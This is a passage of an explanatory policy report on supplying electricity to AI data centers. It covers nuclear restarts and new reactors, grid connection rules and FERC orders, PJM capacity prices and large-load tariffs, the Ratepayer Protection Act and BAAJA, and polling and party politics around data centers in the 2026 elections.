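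Running plants are the fastest source because they already produce power. Amazon agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania through 2042, for about $18 billion, or roughly seven cents per kilowatt-hour. It had first planned to take more of the power directly at a data center beside the plant, but federal regulators objected.

These purchases add no electricity to the grid. If new data centers used all 5,217 megawatts and efficient gas plants replaced that power for everyone else, emissions would rise by about 14 million tons a year. The buyers could still report that they run on nuclear power. The best counterargument is that some of these plants might otherwise have closed. The owner of the Clinton plant in Illinois planned to shut it in 2017 until the state agreed to subsidize it, and Meta's contract begins in June 2027, just as the subsidy ends.

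Upgrades add power, usually through better turbines or more highly enriched fuel. Google's $4.3 billion deal with Constellation will add 890 megawatts, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. The Energy Department's loan offer covers 1.1 gigawatts of upgrades at Constellation plants, and the two probably overlap. Meta is paying for 433 megawatts of upgrades at Vistra's plants, but the last of that power won't arrive until 2034.

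**Restarts** are the cheapest way to add a lot of nuclear power. The 805-megawatt Palisades plant closed in 2022 and will be the first US reactor to return after its owner had begun to decommission it. Holtec, which now owns it, first aimed to have it running by the end of 2025. Fuel loading stopped in September 2026 when a fuel assembly tilted inside the reactor, and engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. All the fuel is now in place, but the reactor has not started and must first pass a long series of tests, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The energy secretary had hoped it would be running by the end of November. Most of its power will go to rural electric cooperatives, not to a technology company.

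Microsoft has contracted for 20 years of output from the 835-megawatt Crane plant, formerly Three Mile Island's Unit 1 (Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979). Constellation closed Unit 1 in 2019 because it was losing money, and expects to reopen it in 2027. The research firm Industrial Info Resources estimates that the restart will cost about $1.6 billion (*Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity*), and a federal loan covers $1 billion. In late September the plant still needed an exemption and three license changes (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Even an existing plant can lack a usable grid connection. Constellation had to get federal approval to transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026).

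The third restart, Duane Arnold in Iowa, is a 615-megawatt plant that should reopen in early 2029 to supply Google. There may be no fourth restart, because owners have started to dismantle most other closed reactors.

The largest promises involve new reactors, which also have the latest delivery dates. Amazon wants 5 gigawatts by 2039 from reactors designed by X-energy, which also designed Long Mott. Google has agreed to buy 500 megawatts from Kairos by 2035, starting with 50 megawatts from Hermes 2 around 2030. Meta has backed as many as eight TerraPower reactors, the first two of which could arrive as early as 2032, and the startup Oklo's 1.2-gigawatt site in Ohio.

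Only a few projects have permits. TerraPower began construction at Kemmerer in April 2026 (Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). It plans to finish in 2030, three years later than the Energy Department first intended, and still needs an operating license (Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, 2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has a permit for Clinch River but no construction date, because it is still negotiating who will share the cost. Its interim chief executive said local customers should not "shoulder the costs of first‑of‑a‑kind technology" (World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026).

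The utility has good reason for caution. Vogtle's cost rose from about $14 billion to $35 billion, and the reactors opened seven years late. Georgia's electricity customers paid for much of that, and their higher bills became an issue in the 2025 utility commission elections. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Smaller reactors may not avoid the problem. Ontario is building four reactors of the Clinch River design and has budgeted C$20.9 billion, about US$15 billion, for 1.2 gigawatts.

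An AI company could afford even Vogtle's price. At 7% interest over 40 years, a gigawatt of capacity would cost about $1.2 billion a year, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a tenth of what the cluster it powered could earn by renting out its computing power. Households and factories could not easily pay that much, which is why the question of who pays for an overrun can stop a project that already has its permit.

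### Does nuclear power take climate politics out of the build-out?

Although both parties want reactors, nuclear power is unlikely to let companies power AI without taking sides on climate before the 2030s. A company that chooses a site in December 2026 will want power between late 2027 and late 2029. By then, the three restarts and all of Constellation's upgrades would add at most 3.4 gigawatts, if they all finish on schedule. Anthropic forecast that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Most of the rest will have to come from gas, solar and batteries, or from coal plants that stay open, and the parties disagree about nearly all of those.

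A new reactor would come even later. If regulators accepted an application in December 2026, a reactor with an 18-month review and a four-year build would produce power in mid-2032. At Vogtle's construction pace, it would be about 2039. By 2032, the chips in a cluster that opens in 2028 will probably be near replacement. Nuclear contracts can still make sense because the site and its grid connection last much longer than the chips, but the contracts do little to supply power for the models that companies are training now.

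Some developers plan to burn gas until their reactors are ready. One is Blue Energy, a startup with a combined gas and nuclear project in Texas, which filed the first part of its reactor application in September 2026. If the reactor is delayed or never built, the site remains a gas plant, with the same emissions and air permits as any other. A state with a binding emissions target would then face the choice that Virginia and Illinois face today, whatever its legislators think of nuclear power.

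Bipartisan support matters more to utilities planning for the mid-2030s. A utility can order a reactor with some confidence that the next administration won't try to stop it halfway, as the Trump administration did with offshore wind. It is less sure what safety rules the reactor will have to meet, or who will pay if the cost doubles.

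## Connecting to the grid and deciding who pays

When a training cluster connects to the public grid, the dispute over who pays is similar to the one over a reactor's cost overrun, but on a larger scale. A gigawatt of new demand can require substations, transmission lines and power plants that cost billions of dollars. Regulators decide how to split that cost between the data center and other electricity customers. The data center's owner often cares more about how long the connection takes than about its share of the cost.

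### From request to connection

A large load usually joins the grid in four steps.

1. The company asks the local utility for a connection, names a site and a number of megawatts, and pays a deposit.
2. Engineers at the utility and the grid operator model the network with the new load added. They look at the hottest and coldest days, and at what would happen if a nearby line or power plant failed.
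3. If something would overload, the engineers list the upgrades needed to prevent it, and the company and the utility agree on who pays for them.
4. The utility builds the upgrades and raises the site's power in stages, often over several years.

The second step is slow largely because each study depends on the other projects in line. Engineers have to assume that the projects ahead will be built, and they may have to start again when one is withdrawn. Many are withdrawn, because developers often file the same project with several utilities and go with the first to answer.

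Texas is trying to reduce repeated work by studying grid connection requests in batches. In June 2026 its regulators approved a first batch for loads of 75 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters, and expected to take applications for the next in summer 2027. But a company that just misses a batch could wait most of a year for its study to begin.

Grid upgrades usually take even longer. A large transformer can take two to four years to arrive, and a new long-distance transmission line often takes a decade, so connecting a data center can take far longer than building it.

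Much of the new capacity would sit idle most of the time because engineers size the grid for a few dozen extreme hours a year. A customer that agrees to stop drawing power in those hours needs fewer upgrades. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing US system could take on 76 gigawatts of new large loads if those loads cut their yearly use by 0.25%, the equivalent of about 22 hours of complete shutdown. The estimate leaves out local bottlenecks, so the real figure is probably lower, but even a third of it would be about equal to the power demand of all the AI data centers in the country.

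### What FERC has ordered

Until recently, few grid operators offered data centers that bargain. FERC, the federal energy regulator, has spent more than a year trying to get them to offer it.

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department invoked a rarely used power to make FERC consider national rules for connecting large loads. According to the law firm White & Case, the department proposed covering facilities of 20 megawatts or more and asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over loads that connect directly to interstate transmission lines.

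FERC acted first on a narrower problem, co-location, which means placing a data center next to a power plant so that it draws little or no power through the public grid. Amazon originally planned to do this at the Susquehanna nuclear plant. Co-location can be fast, but if the plant breaks down, the data center may suddenly need the grid, which other customers have paid for. In December 2025, FERC found that the grid operator PJM's co-location rules were unfair and ordered it to offer new kinds of service.

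National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes how the services will work after a second order on June 18, 2026. The table compares them with ordinary full service.

| Service | What the customer can draw from the grid | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Full network service | Its whole demand at any hour | A wait until all the upgrades are finished |
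| Interim service | Its whole demand when the grid has room | Interruptions until the upgrades are finished, when it converts to full service |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed number of megawatts at any hour | Equipment that holds it to that number, and no switch to non-firm service for five years |
| Non-firm contract demand | A chosen number of megawatts, which can be zero, when the grid has room | Disconnection before any firm customer, at a lower price |

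The owner of a one-gigawatt cluster beside an 800-megawatt gas plant could reserve 200 megawatts of firm grid service and 800 of non-firm. If the plant failed, the cluster would keep running on grid power on a mild day, but PJM could limit it to 200 megawatts during a heat wave.

Accepting occasional power interruptions is worthwhile for a company that wants to connect quickly. At a rental revenue of $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, an hour without power costs about $1.3 million, and 100 such hours a year cost about $126 million. Connecting one year earlier brings in about as much revenue as 87 years of those interruptions would lose. A training run can save its progress and resume after an interruption, but a cluster that serves customers would have to move their requests elsewhere.

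FERC required penalties to enforce customers' promises to limit their demand. A customer that ignores an order to cut its demand, or whose control equipment fails, loses the new services the second time this happens. PJM had proposed ending them after one failure. A customer that draws more than its reserved amount, even for five minutes, is charged twice the firm rate, and the charge rises with repeated breaches.

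PJM proposed to start all three services on June 1, 2029, because it first has to change its market software and the way it buys power plant capacity. A site finished at the end of 2027 would have to wait 17 months to use them. FERC called the matter urgent and told PJM to explain whether any of the services could start earlier.

In June, FERC opened cases on the same day against all six of the grid operators it regulates, from California to New England, telling each to justify its rules for large loads or propose new ones by August 17. The orders cover how quickly operators study requests and how they keep costs from shifting to other customers. They don't cover utilities outside the six regions, including most of those in the Southeast, or the main Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority.

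### After August 2026

Progress since then has been uneven, and PJM has had the most trouble. After falling short of its targets for spare capacity, it planned an emergency purchase of power supplies, known as the backstop, with offers accepted from September 30. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reports that PJM then delayed the purchase.

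The Energy Department pressed the same point in a filing that October. It wanted PJM to track which data centers open, shrink or disappear, so that the cost of new power plants falls on the customers that caused it, according to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026).

PJM's backstop procurement may be small. PJM first aimed to buy 6,800 megawatts, but the investment bank Jefferies said the total could be as low as 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). A cut of about 6,000 megawatts is less than 4% of PJM's peak demand. The shortage is a small difference between much larger supply and demand figures, so modest errors in forecasting data center demand can nearly eliminate or double it.

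On October 9, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan for connecting large loads. Under the plan, a data center that didn't bring enough new generation of its own would have been among the first to lose power in a shortage. FERC held that this intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

In November, PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants in a single one-year review. Other grid operators proposed rules on flexible loads, data centers that bring their own capacity, and cost disclosure (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A one-year review would be an improvement, but it would not shorten the construction that follows.

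### Who has jurisdiction

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and leaves retail sales and local distribution lines to the states. A data center that connects directly to a high-voltage interstate line is a retail customer using a federally regulated line, so both FERC and the states can claim authority over it.

Supporters of federal control point out that a gigawatt load in Virginia affects prices and reliability in Ohio, and that companies would rather follow one set of rules than thirty. State regulators answer that deciding who gets electricity and on what terms has always been their job, and that they have to face angry customers.

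FERC has mostly avoided a confrontation with the states. Its December 2025 order claimed authority over how generators connect and sell into wholesale markets but left retail sales and utilities' exclusive territories to the states, according to JD Supra's *FERC's PJM Co-Location Order*. In June it chose to pursue six separate cases instead of the national rule the Energy Department had suggested. The chairman, Laura Swett, a Trump appointee, said this would be faster. Separate cases are probably also easier to defend in court.

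Party affiliation predicts little on this issue. A Republican administration asked for more federal power over a matter that conservatives normally leave to the states, and a commission with a Republican chairman then struck down PJM's plan, partly to protect the states.

### The price of capacity

Besides paying for wires, every customer in PJM pays for power plants to be available. PJM sets the price of this capacity in auctions held before the year it covers, and utilities pass the cost on in their bills. The table gives the price for most of the region and the cost to a cluster that draws one gigawatt during the hours of highest demand.

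| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Cost of one gigawatt for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $34 | $12 million |
| 2024 | $29 | $11 million |
| 2025 | $270 | $99 million |
| 2026 | $329 | $120 million |
| 2027 | $333 | $122 million |

The price rose more than ninefold in one year, partly because of data centers, but also because old plants were closing and PJM had begun to give many plants lower reliability ratings. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, then negotiated a cap with PJM, and the last two prices in the table are at that cap. Without the cap, the price for 2027 would have been about $530. In January 2026 the White House and governors of both parties asked PJM to keep the cap for two more auctions.

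Power plant owners argue that a price cap discourages the construction that would end the shortage. The auction for 2027 gives them some support, since it fell about 6,600 megawatts short of what PJM needs for reliability, according to Certrec, a regulatory compliance firm. But a turbine ordered on the day of the auction might not have arrived until the 2030s, so a higher price could not have produced much new supply by 2027 and would mainly have raised the income of existing plants.

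These prices matter little to a cluster's owner. The $122 million a year is about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour at 90% use, while a month's delay costs a gigawatt cluster roughly $900 million in lost revenue. Opening a month sooner would therefore be worth more than seven years of payments at the capped price, or nearly five at the uncapped price.

A price that barely matters to a data center's operator gives the operator little reason to wait, use less power or build elsewhere. Households and factories in the same region pay the same price per megawatt, and it does affect them.

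### Special rates for large loads

Utilities and state regulators have responded with special rates, known as tariffs, that apply only to very large customers. Most address the risk that a utility builds infrastructure for a data center that never arrives, or leaves after five years, and then has to recover the cost from its other customers.

In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved some of the strictest payment rules for data centers, covering the utility AEP Ohio. A new data center above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power it signs up for, whether or not it uses it, for up to 12 years. The utility's list of proposed data centers then shrank from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. The rules cost little for companies that expect to fill their sites, because they would pay for that power anyway.

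Virginia approved a similar rate for Dominion in November 2025, to take effect in January 2027. Customers of 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their generation capacity. The lower minimum for generation leaves other customers with more of the risk if a cluster closes early, and the plants Dominion is building will last much longer than the contracts.

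Texas set its rules in Senate Bill 6, a state law that Republican governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. It covers loads of 75 megawatts or more. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for a study of its connection, show that it controls the site and disclose whether it is seeking the same connection elsewhere in the state. Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. A gigawatt cluster earns the minimum fee in about five minutes, so the disclosure rule and the proof of site control probably do more than the fee to remove duplicate requests.

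The law also required regulators to reconsider how they divide the cost of transmission lines. Texas had charged its largest customers according to their use in four 15-minute periods each summer. A company that guessed those periods correctly and switched off could avoid most of its share, and other customers made up the difference.

### Company promises

In early 2026 the companies began promising to cover the costs of supplying their data centers with power. Microsoft said in January that it would ask utilities to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it. Anthropic said in February that it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need. In March, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay for the related upgrades.

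These promises cost little compared with the revenue at stake, so the companies have good reason to keep them if doing so shortens the wait for approval. But the pledge is voluntary, and neither a utility nor a household can sue to enforce it. It is also hard to say which upgrades a data center needs, because a new line can serve a cluster, a growing suburb and a wind farm, and engineers can defend several ways of dividing its cost.

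### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Members of both parties wanted to turn the promises into law, but they disagreed about how. The Ratepayer Protection Act was meant to have loads of 100 megawatts or more pay for any generation, transmission or distribution upgrades they needed. According to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge*, it would have required state utility commissions to consider such rules. Congress has often used this approach since 1978 because states set retail rates, and a state can decline to adopt a rule after considering it.

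The House passed the bill almost unanimously on September 16, 2026. The next day Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected. Heinrich had his own bill, which would have worked through FERC. It was mandatory but covered only transmission.

On September 30, the bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate. Four Democrats supported it (Boudreaux, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*, 2026). Republicans presented it as protection for communities facing higher bills. Democrats said it didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*) and was mostly political messaging (National Journal, *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain*, 2026).

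Both sides also had the midterm elections in mind. Husted was running against former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, and passing the bill would have given Husted a victory on the race's main issue, according to a Punchbowl News report quoted in Goddard's *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (2026). Nearly every House Democrat had voted for the same text two weeks earlier, so the election probably explains part of the Senate result.

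The Democrats' objection to the bill was nonetheless real. On the day of the vote, Heinrich and three other senators presented the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting law that Trump later signed. It requires data centers to pay their transmission costs "rather than relying on a voluntary structure" (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*). Days before the Senate passed it, an amendment seemed to exempt some facilities that provide internet access or information services. That alarmed supporters for about 48 hours, but it came to nothing.

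The consulting firm Grid Strategies estimates that data centers will pay $55 billion toward transmission under the new law, $35 billion more than they otherwise would (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues 2026, *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*). *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards 2026) reports that the estimate covers ten years and that states could use the money to lower rates for existing customers. The extra $3.5 billion a year would save each of the country's roughly 130 million households about $27 a year if all of it went to them. The full $5.5 billion a year, spread over 50 gigawatts of data centers, comes to $110 million per gigawatt, close to the price of capacity in PJM.

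The law leaves most of the details to FERC, which has to write rules that affect retail bills without repeating the mistake it found in PJM's plan. Lawsuits over the limits of federal authority seem likely.

### Power lines between states

Getting transmission lines approved is harder than getting the money for them. A high-voltage line that crosses several states usually needs approval from each state's utility commission, which weighs only the costs and benefits to its own state. Heatmap's *The Data Center Transmission Brawls Are Just Getting Started* describes a line from Pennsylvania to Maryland that Pennsylvania's commission opposed because exporting cheap power would raise bills in Pennsylvania.

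Most of these disputes don't divide neatly along party lines. The Mid-Atlantic Resiliency Link, a four-state line that PJM approved to meet rising demand, has angered landowners in Republican West Virginia, and the state's Democratic legislators are urging the state commission to reject it. Some conservation groups in Virginia also oppose new lines because they expect the lines to carry coal and gas power to data centers. In Heatmap's polling, Democrats and Republicans were both mostly neutral about large power lines.

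Grain Belt Express is the clearest case in which party politics set back a transmission line. Invenergy plans to run the line about 800 miles from wind farms in western Kansas through Missouri and Illinois, with a capacity of up to 5 gigawatts. Missouri landowners had fought it for more than a decade over the use of eminent domain, the power to take land for a public purpose. In November 2024 the Biden administration offered the project a $4.9 billion loan guarantee. The Energy Department canceled the guarantee in July 2025, after Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, appealed to Trump to do so.

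Invenergy said it would continue with private money, so the decision delayed the line or made it more expensive but did not end the project. Landowners would probably have opposed a line carrying gas power too, but the White House might not have listened to them. Hawley was later one of only two Republican senators to vote against the permitting law.

That law gives FERC more authority to approve major interstate lines, and lets it review an application while the states are still considering theirs. Josh Harder, a California Democrat in the House, thinks the law's cost-sharing rules matter most, because states often fight a line over who pays for it (DiGangi 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*). Planning and building lines takes so long that few of those that benefit from the law will carry power before the 2030s.

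### Do data centers raise household bills?

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity rates, depending on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and wires and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to recover that spending. If a data center buys another 2 terawatt-hours and the existing equipment can serve it, the charge falls to 8.3 cents because the same $1 billion is spread over 12 terawatt-hours. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year on new equipment, the charge rises to 10.8 cents, unless the data center pays the extra.

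The best evidence that growth in electricity demand lowers bills comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which compared states from 2019 to 2024. Average inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall where demand grew most, and a 10% rise in demand was associated with prices about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Storms, wildfires and spending on local distribution lines explained more of the price increases that people noticed. But in those years many utilities still had spare capacity, and PJM's capacity price had not yet jumped.

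In December 2024, Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them under existing rates, but projected that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040.

The strongest evidence of harm already done comes from PJM. Its independent market monitor reran three auctions without existing and expected data centers, and attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total cost to them. Their share for the year beginning in June 2027 was $6.5 billion. If households pay about 40% of that, each of the region's roughly 27 million households would pay close to $100 a year. The estimate includes some data centers that may never open, but the bill would have been higher without the price cap.

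Charging data centers their full share would not undo this increase. PJM's auction sets a single price for most of the region, so when new demand raises that price, households pay more even if data centers cover their own costs. Special rates and the new transmission law don't directly change the auction price. It falls if more power plants open or if fewer data centers open than expected.

For the same reason, PJM's method of forecasting demand has become a dispute about money. In November 2026, the utility company Exelon asked FERC to order a "prompt" auction (Howland 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). Such an auction is held shortly before the year it covers, when it is clearer which data centers exist. It would stop customers from paying for planned clusters that don't exist, but it would give builders of new power plants much less notice of what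 they will earn.

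## What voters and parties want from data centers

Concerns about higher bills, water use and noise, along with distrust of technology companies, helped make data centers an issue in the 2026 elections. Most voters in both parties don't want a data center near their homes. Democrats object more than Republicans do, and if that gap keeps growing, companies choosing sites will have to give more weight to which party runs the state.

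### Opposition to a nearby site

According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of people surveyed in March 2026 opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Majorities of both parties opposed a data center, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans.

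Quinnipiac University's polls gave similar results. In February, Pennsylvania voters opposed a data center in their community by nearly 70% to 20%, with more opposition among Democrats than Republicans (CBS News, *Quinnipiac poll takes pulse of Pennsylvania voters*). In March, 65% of Americans opposed the construction of data centers (Quorum Report, *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers*, 2026).

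The table compares party differences in five 2026 polls, by Gallup, the polling firm Change Research (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026), POLITICO, and CBS News. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) describes the POLITICO poll, and the pollster Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) collects the party figures from the CBS News exit poll.

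| Poll | Where the data center would be | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | In your area | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| Change Research, April | Local | 73–76% | 53–55% | About 20 |
| Annenberg, June–July | In your area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| POLITICO, July | Within 3 miles of home | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 |
| CBS News exit poll, November | In your community | 87% | 62% | 25 |

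The gaps are easier to compare across polls than the levels of support, because the polls asked different questions. Annenberg, for example, let people say they neither supported nor opposed a site, and a quarter chose that answer. The exit poll covers only people who voted, and they tend to be more partisan than the general public.

People also object more as the site gets closer. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centers in the country as a whole, 52% in their state and 65% in their own town, according to Lundry. In Change Research's April survey, about half of Republicans supported building data centers nationally, but a small majority opposed one locally. A voter who wants the United States to lead in AI can consistently hold both views, but this doesn't help developers, because any site they choose will be near some voters.

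Support for building data centers has fallen quickly, whether the sites are near voters or far away. In March 2025, 65% of voters favored building them across the country and 14% opposed it. By April 2026, about 36% were in favor and 53% were opposed, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

### Separating the site from AI and climate

The Annenberg survey suggests that opposition to local data centers has little to do with dislike of AI. Opposition to a local data center rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, but the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed (42%, then 39%). Among people who never used AI, 54% expected a negative effect, compared with 29% of heavy users, yet the two groups opposed a data center in their area at similar rates (64% and 60%). In a separate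 test by Change Research, mentioning AI in a question about data centers raised national opposition only from 51% to 55%.

Environmental views matter more. In Gallup's survey, 78% of people who worry about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. Gallup's question about environmental worry covers far more than climate change, since someone can worry about a river and care little about carbon dioxide.

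A better test of the climate motive is whether people would accept a data center that ran on clean power. Climate Power, an advocacy group that campaigns for clean energy, polled people on this with the firm Blue Rose Research in February 2026. Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents by 25 points when the data center used clean energy, and that opponents led by 16 points when it used fossil fuels. This large swing implies that some objectors would change their minds, but it probably overstates how many. Climate Power has an interest in the result, and poll respondents don't have to live near the data center or wonder whether its solar farm will be built.

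### Reasons in each party

In January 2026, Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad for five things (*How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*, 2026). The shares answering "mostly bad" are low partly because a quarter of the public had heard nothing about data centers.

| Mostly bad for | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
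| The environment | 50% | 31% | 19 |
| Home energy costs | 44% | 33% | 11 |
| Quality of life nearby | 37% | 24% | 13 |
| Local jobs | 18% | 12% | 6 |
| Local tax revenue | 15% | 10% | 5 |

Democrats put the environment first, while Republicans put energy costs first by only two points. Liberal Democrats account for much of the difference between the parties. Two-thirds of them called data centers bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats, who are much closer to Republicans. Jobs are the industry's best argument. More people thought data centers were good for local jobs than bad (25% to 15%), and in Gallup's polling 55% of those who favored a local site mentioned jobs.

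Politicians' complaints about data centers differ by party more than voters' do. According to research quoted in Grist from Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes, Republican officials often object to tax breaks and grid strain, while Democrats focus on pollution and resource use. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote, conservatives are fighting a 40,000-acre project over its tax breaks and its effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Water seems to matter at least as much to rural Republicans as to environmental groups.

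Polls differ on how much electricity bills drive opposition to data centers. When Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% each for water and energy. Only about one in five gave an economic reason, such as higher bills. Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, concludes that people care more about what a data center does to their community than about power prices, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Another Gallup result supports his conclusion. Among people worried about the cost and availability of energy, 73% opposed a local data center, but so did 65% of people who weren't worried.

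Lundry thinks electricity bills are voters' main concern about data centers. In an OpenAI-funded TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters in October, 23% named higher bills as their main worry, ahead of harm from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water (13%). Volcovici and Lange report that 77% of people in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, with similar shares in each party, feared that AI would make electricity more expensive. Bills could be the top worry without explaining why one person opposes a site and another accepts it, because the worry is so widely shared. A worry shared across parties also gives politicians something to say to the whole electorate.

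### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Candidates first tested the issue on a large scale in November 2025. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" for the grid. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill won after backing a bill to make data centers help fund grid upgrades and renewable energy. Two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, won the Georgia utility commission seats. Fortune (2025) called the results an early glimpse of a possible "sleeper issue" for 2026. In exit polls, voters in Virginia and New Jersey named the economy or the cost of living as a top concern (Zahn, 2025, *How the economy flipped from a red to blue issue*), so data centers were at most one part of a larger complaint.

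Candidates' ads mentioned data centers a handful of times in January 2026 and about 164 times in August, according to MPR News (2026). By November, campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, and Democrats had outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Both figures come from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact and appeared in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

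On November 3, Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Several of those states have many data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals. Abbott's own position had already shifted considerably, and in June he urged legislators to regulate the industry aggressively. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio".

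Some Democratic incumbents also changed position. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had welcomed data centers. In a July Quinnipiac poll, 56% of voters approved of him overall but only 24% approved of his handling of data centers. In August he announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the country, and he and his Republican opponent ran ads attacking each other's past support for the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Wisconsin, David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him, then supported one and went on to win.

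Data Center Watch counted 34 races for governor in which the AP had called a winner. Of the 34 winners, 32 supported tighter rules for data centers and 12 supported a ban or a moratorium.

### Whether the issue decided races

Data centers mattered to many voters but were not among the top issues for most, so the results don't show that data centers decided any race. Lundry reports that in NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been crucial or major in deciding how they voted for Congress. But 90% said the same of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living and 74% of the war in Iran. When TrueDot.ai asked voters for the single most important issue, 3% named data centers, ranking them 14th of 15 issues.

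Voters' answers about whether data centers influenced their vote depended heavily on how the question was asked. TrueDot.ai split its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because people who are asked how much something mattered are reluctant to say it didn't. OpenAI would presumably prefer the lower figure, but a random split is hard to bias.

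The case that it was a data center election rests mainly on exit polls and the dozens of local measures that restricted data centers. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), from Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors building them, makes that case but also gives evidence against it. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. The article attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Another possible explanation is that candidates in the hardest races were the ones looking for a new issue.

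The count of winning governors has a similar weakness because it leaves out the losers. If most of them also wanted tighter rules, as the loser in Pennsylvania did, the position didn't help anyone win. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican.

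The effect on policy may matter more to a builder than the effect on votes. Politicians act on what they believe about an election, so a new governor who thinks a promise on data centers helped win it will try to keep that promise.

### Splits inside the parties

Trump has been the industry's most prominent defender. In remarks broadcast by OPB, he said that if he were a mayor or governor who could get a data center, "I would absolutely want it, because the jobs are enormous". In a social media post, he warned that communities that refused data centers would end up poor. House Republican leaders have concentrated on faster permits. The Ratepayer Protection Act they passed would have let states decline its rules.

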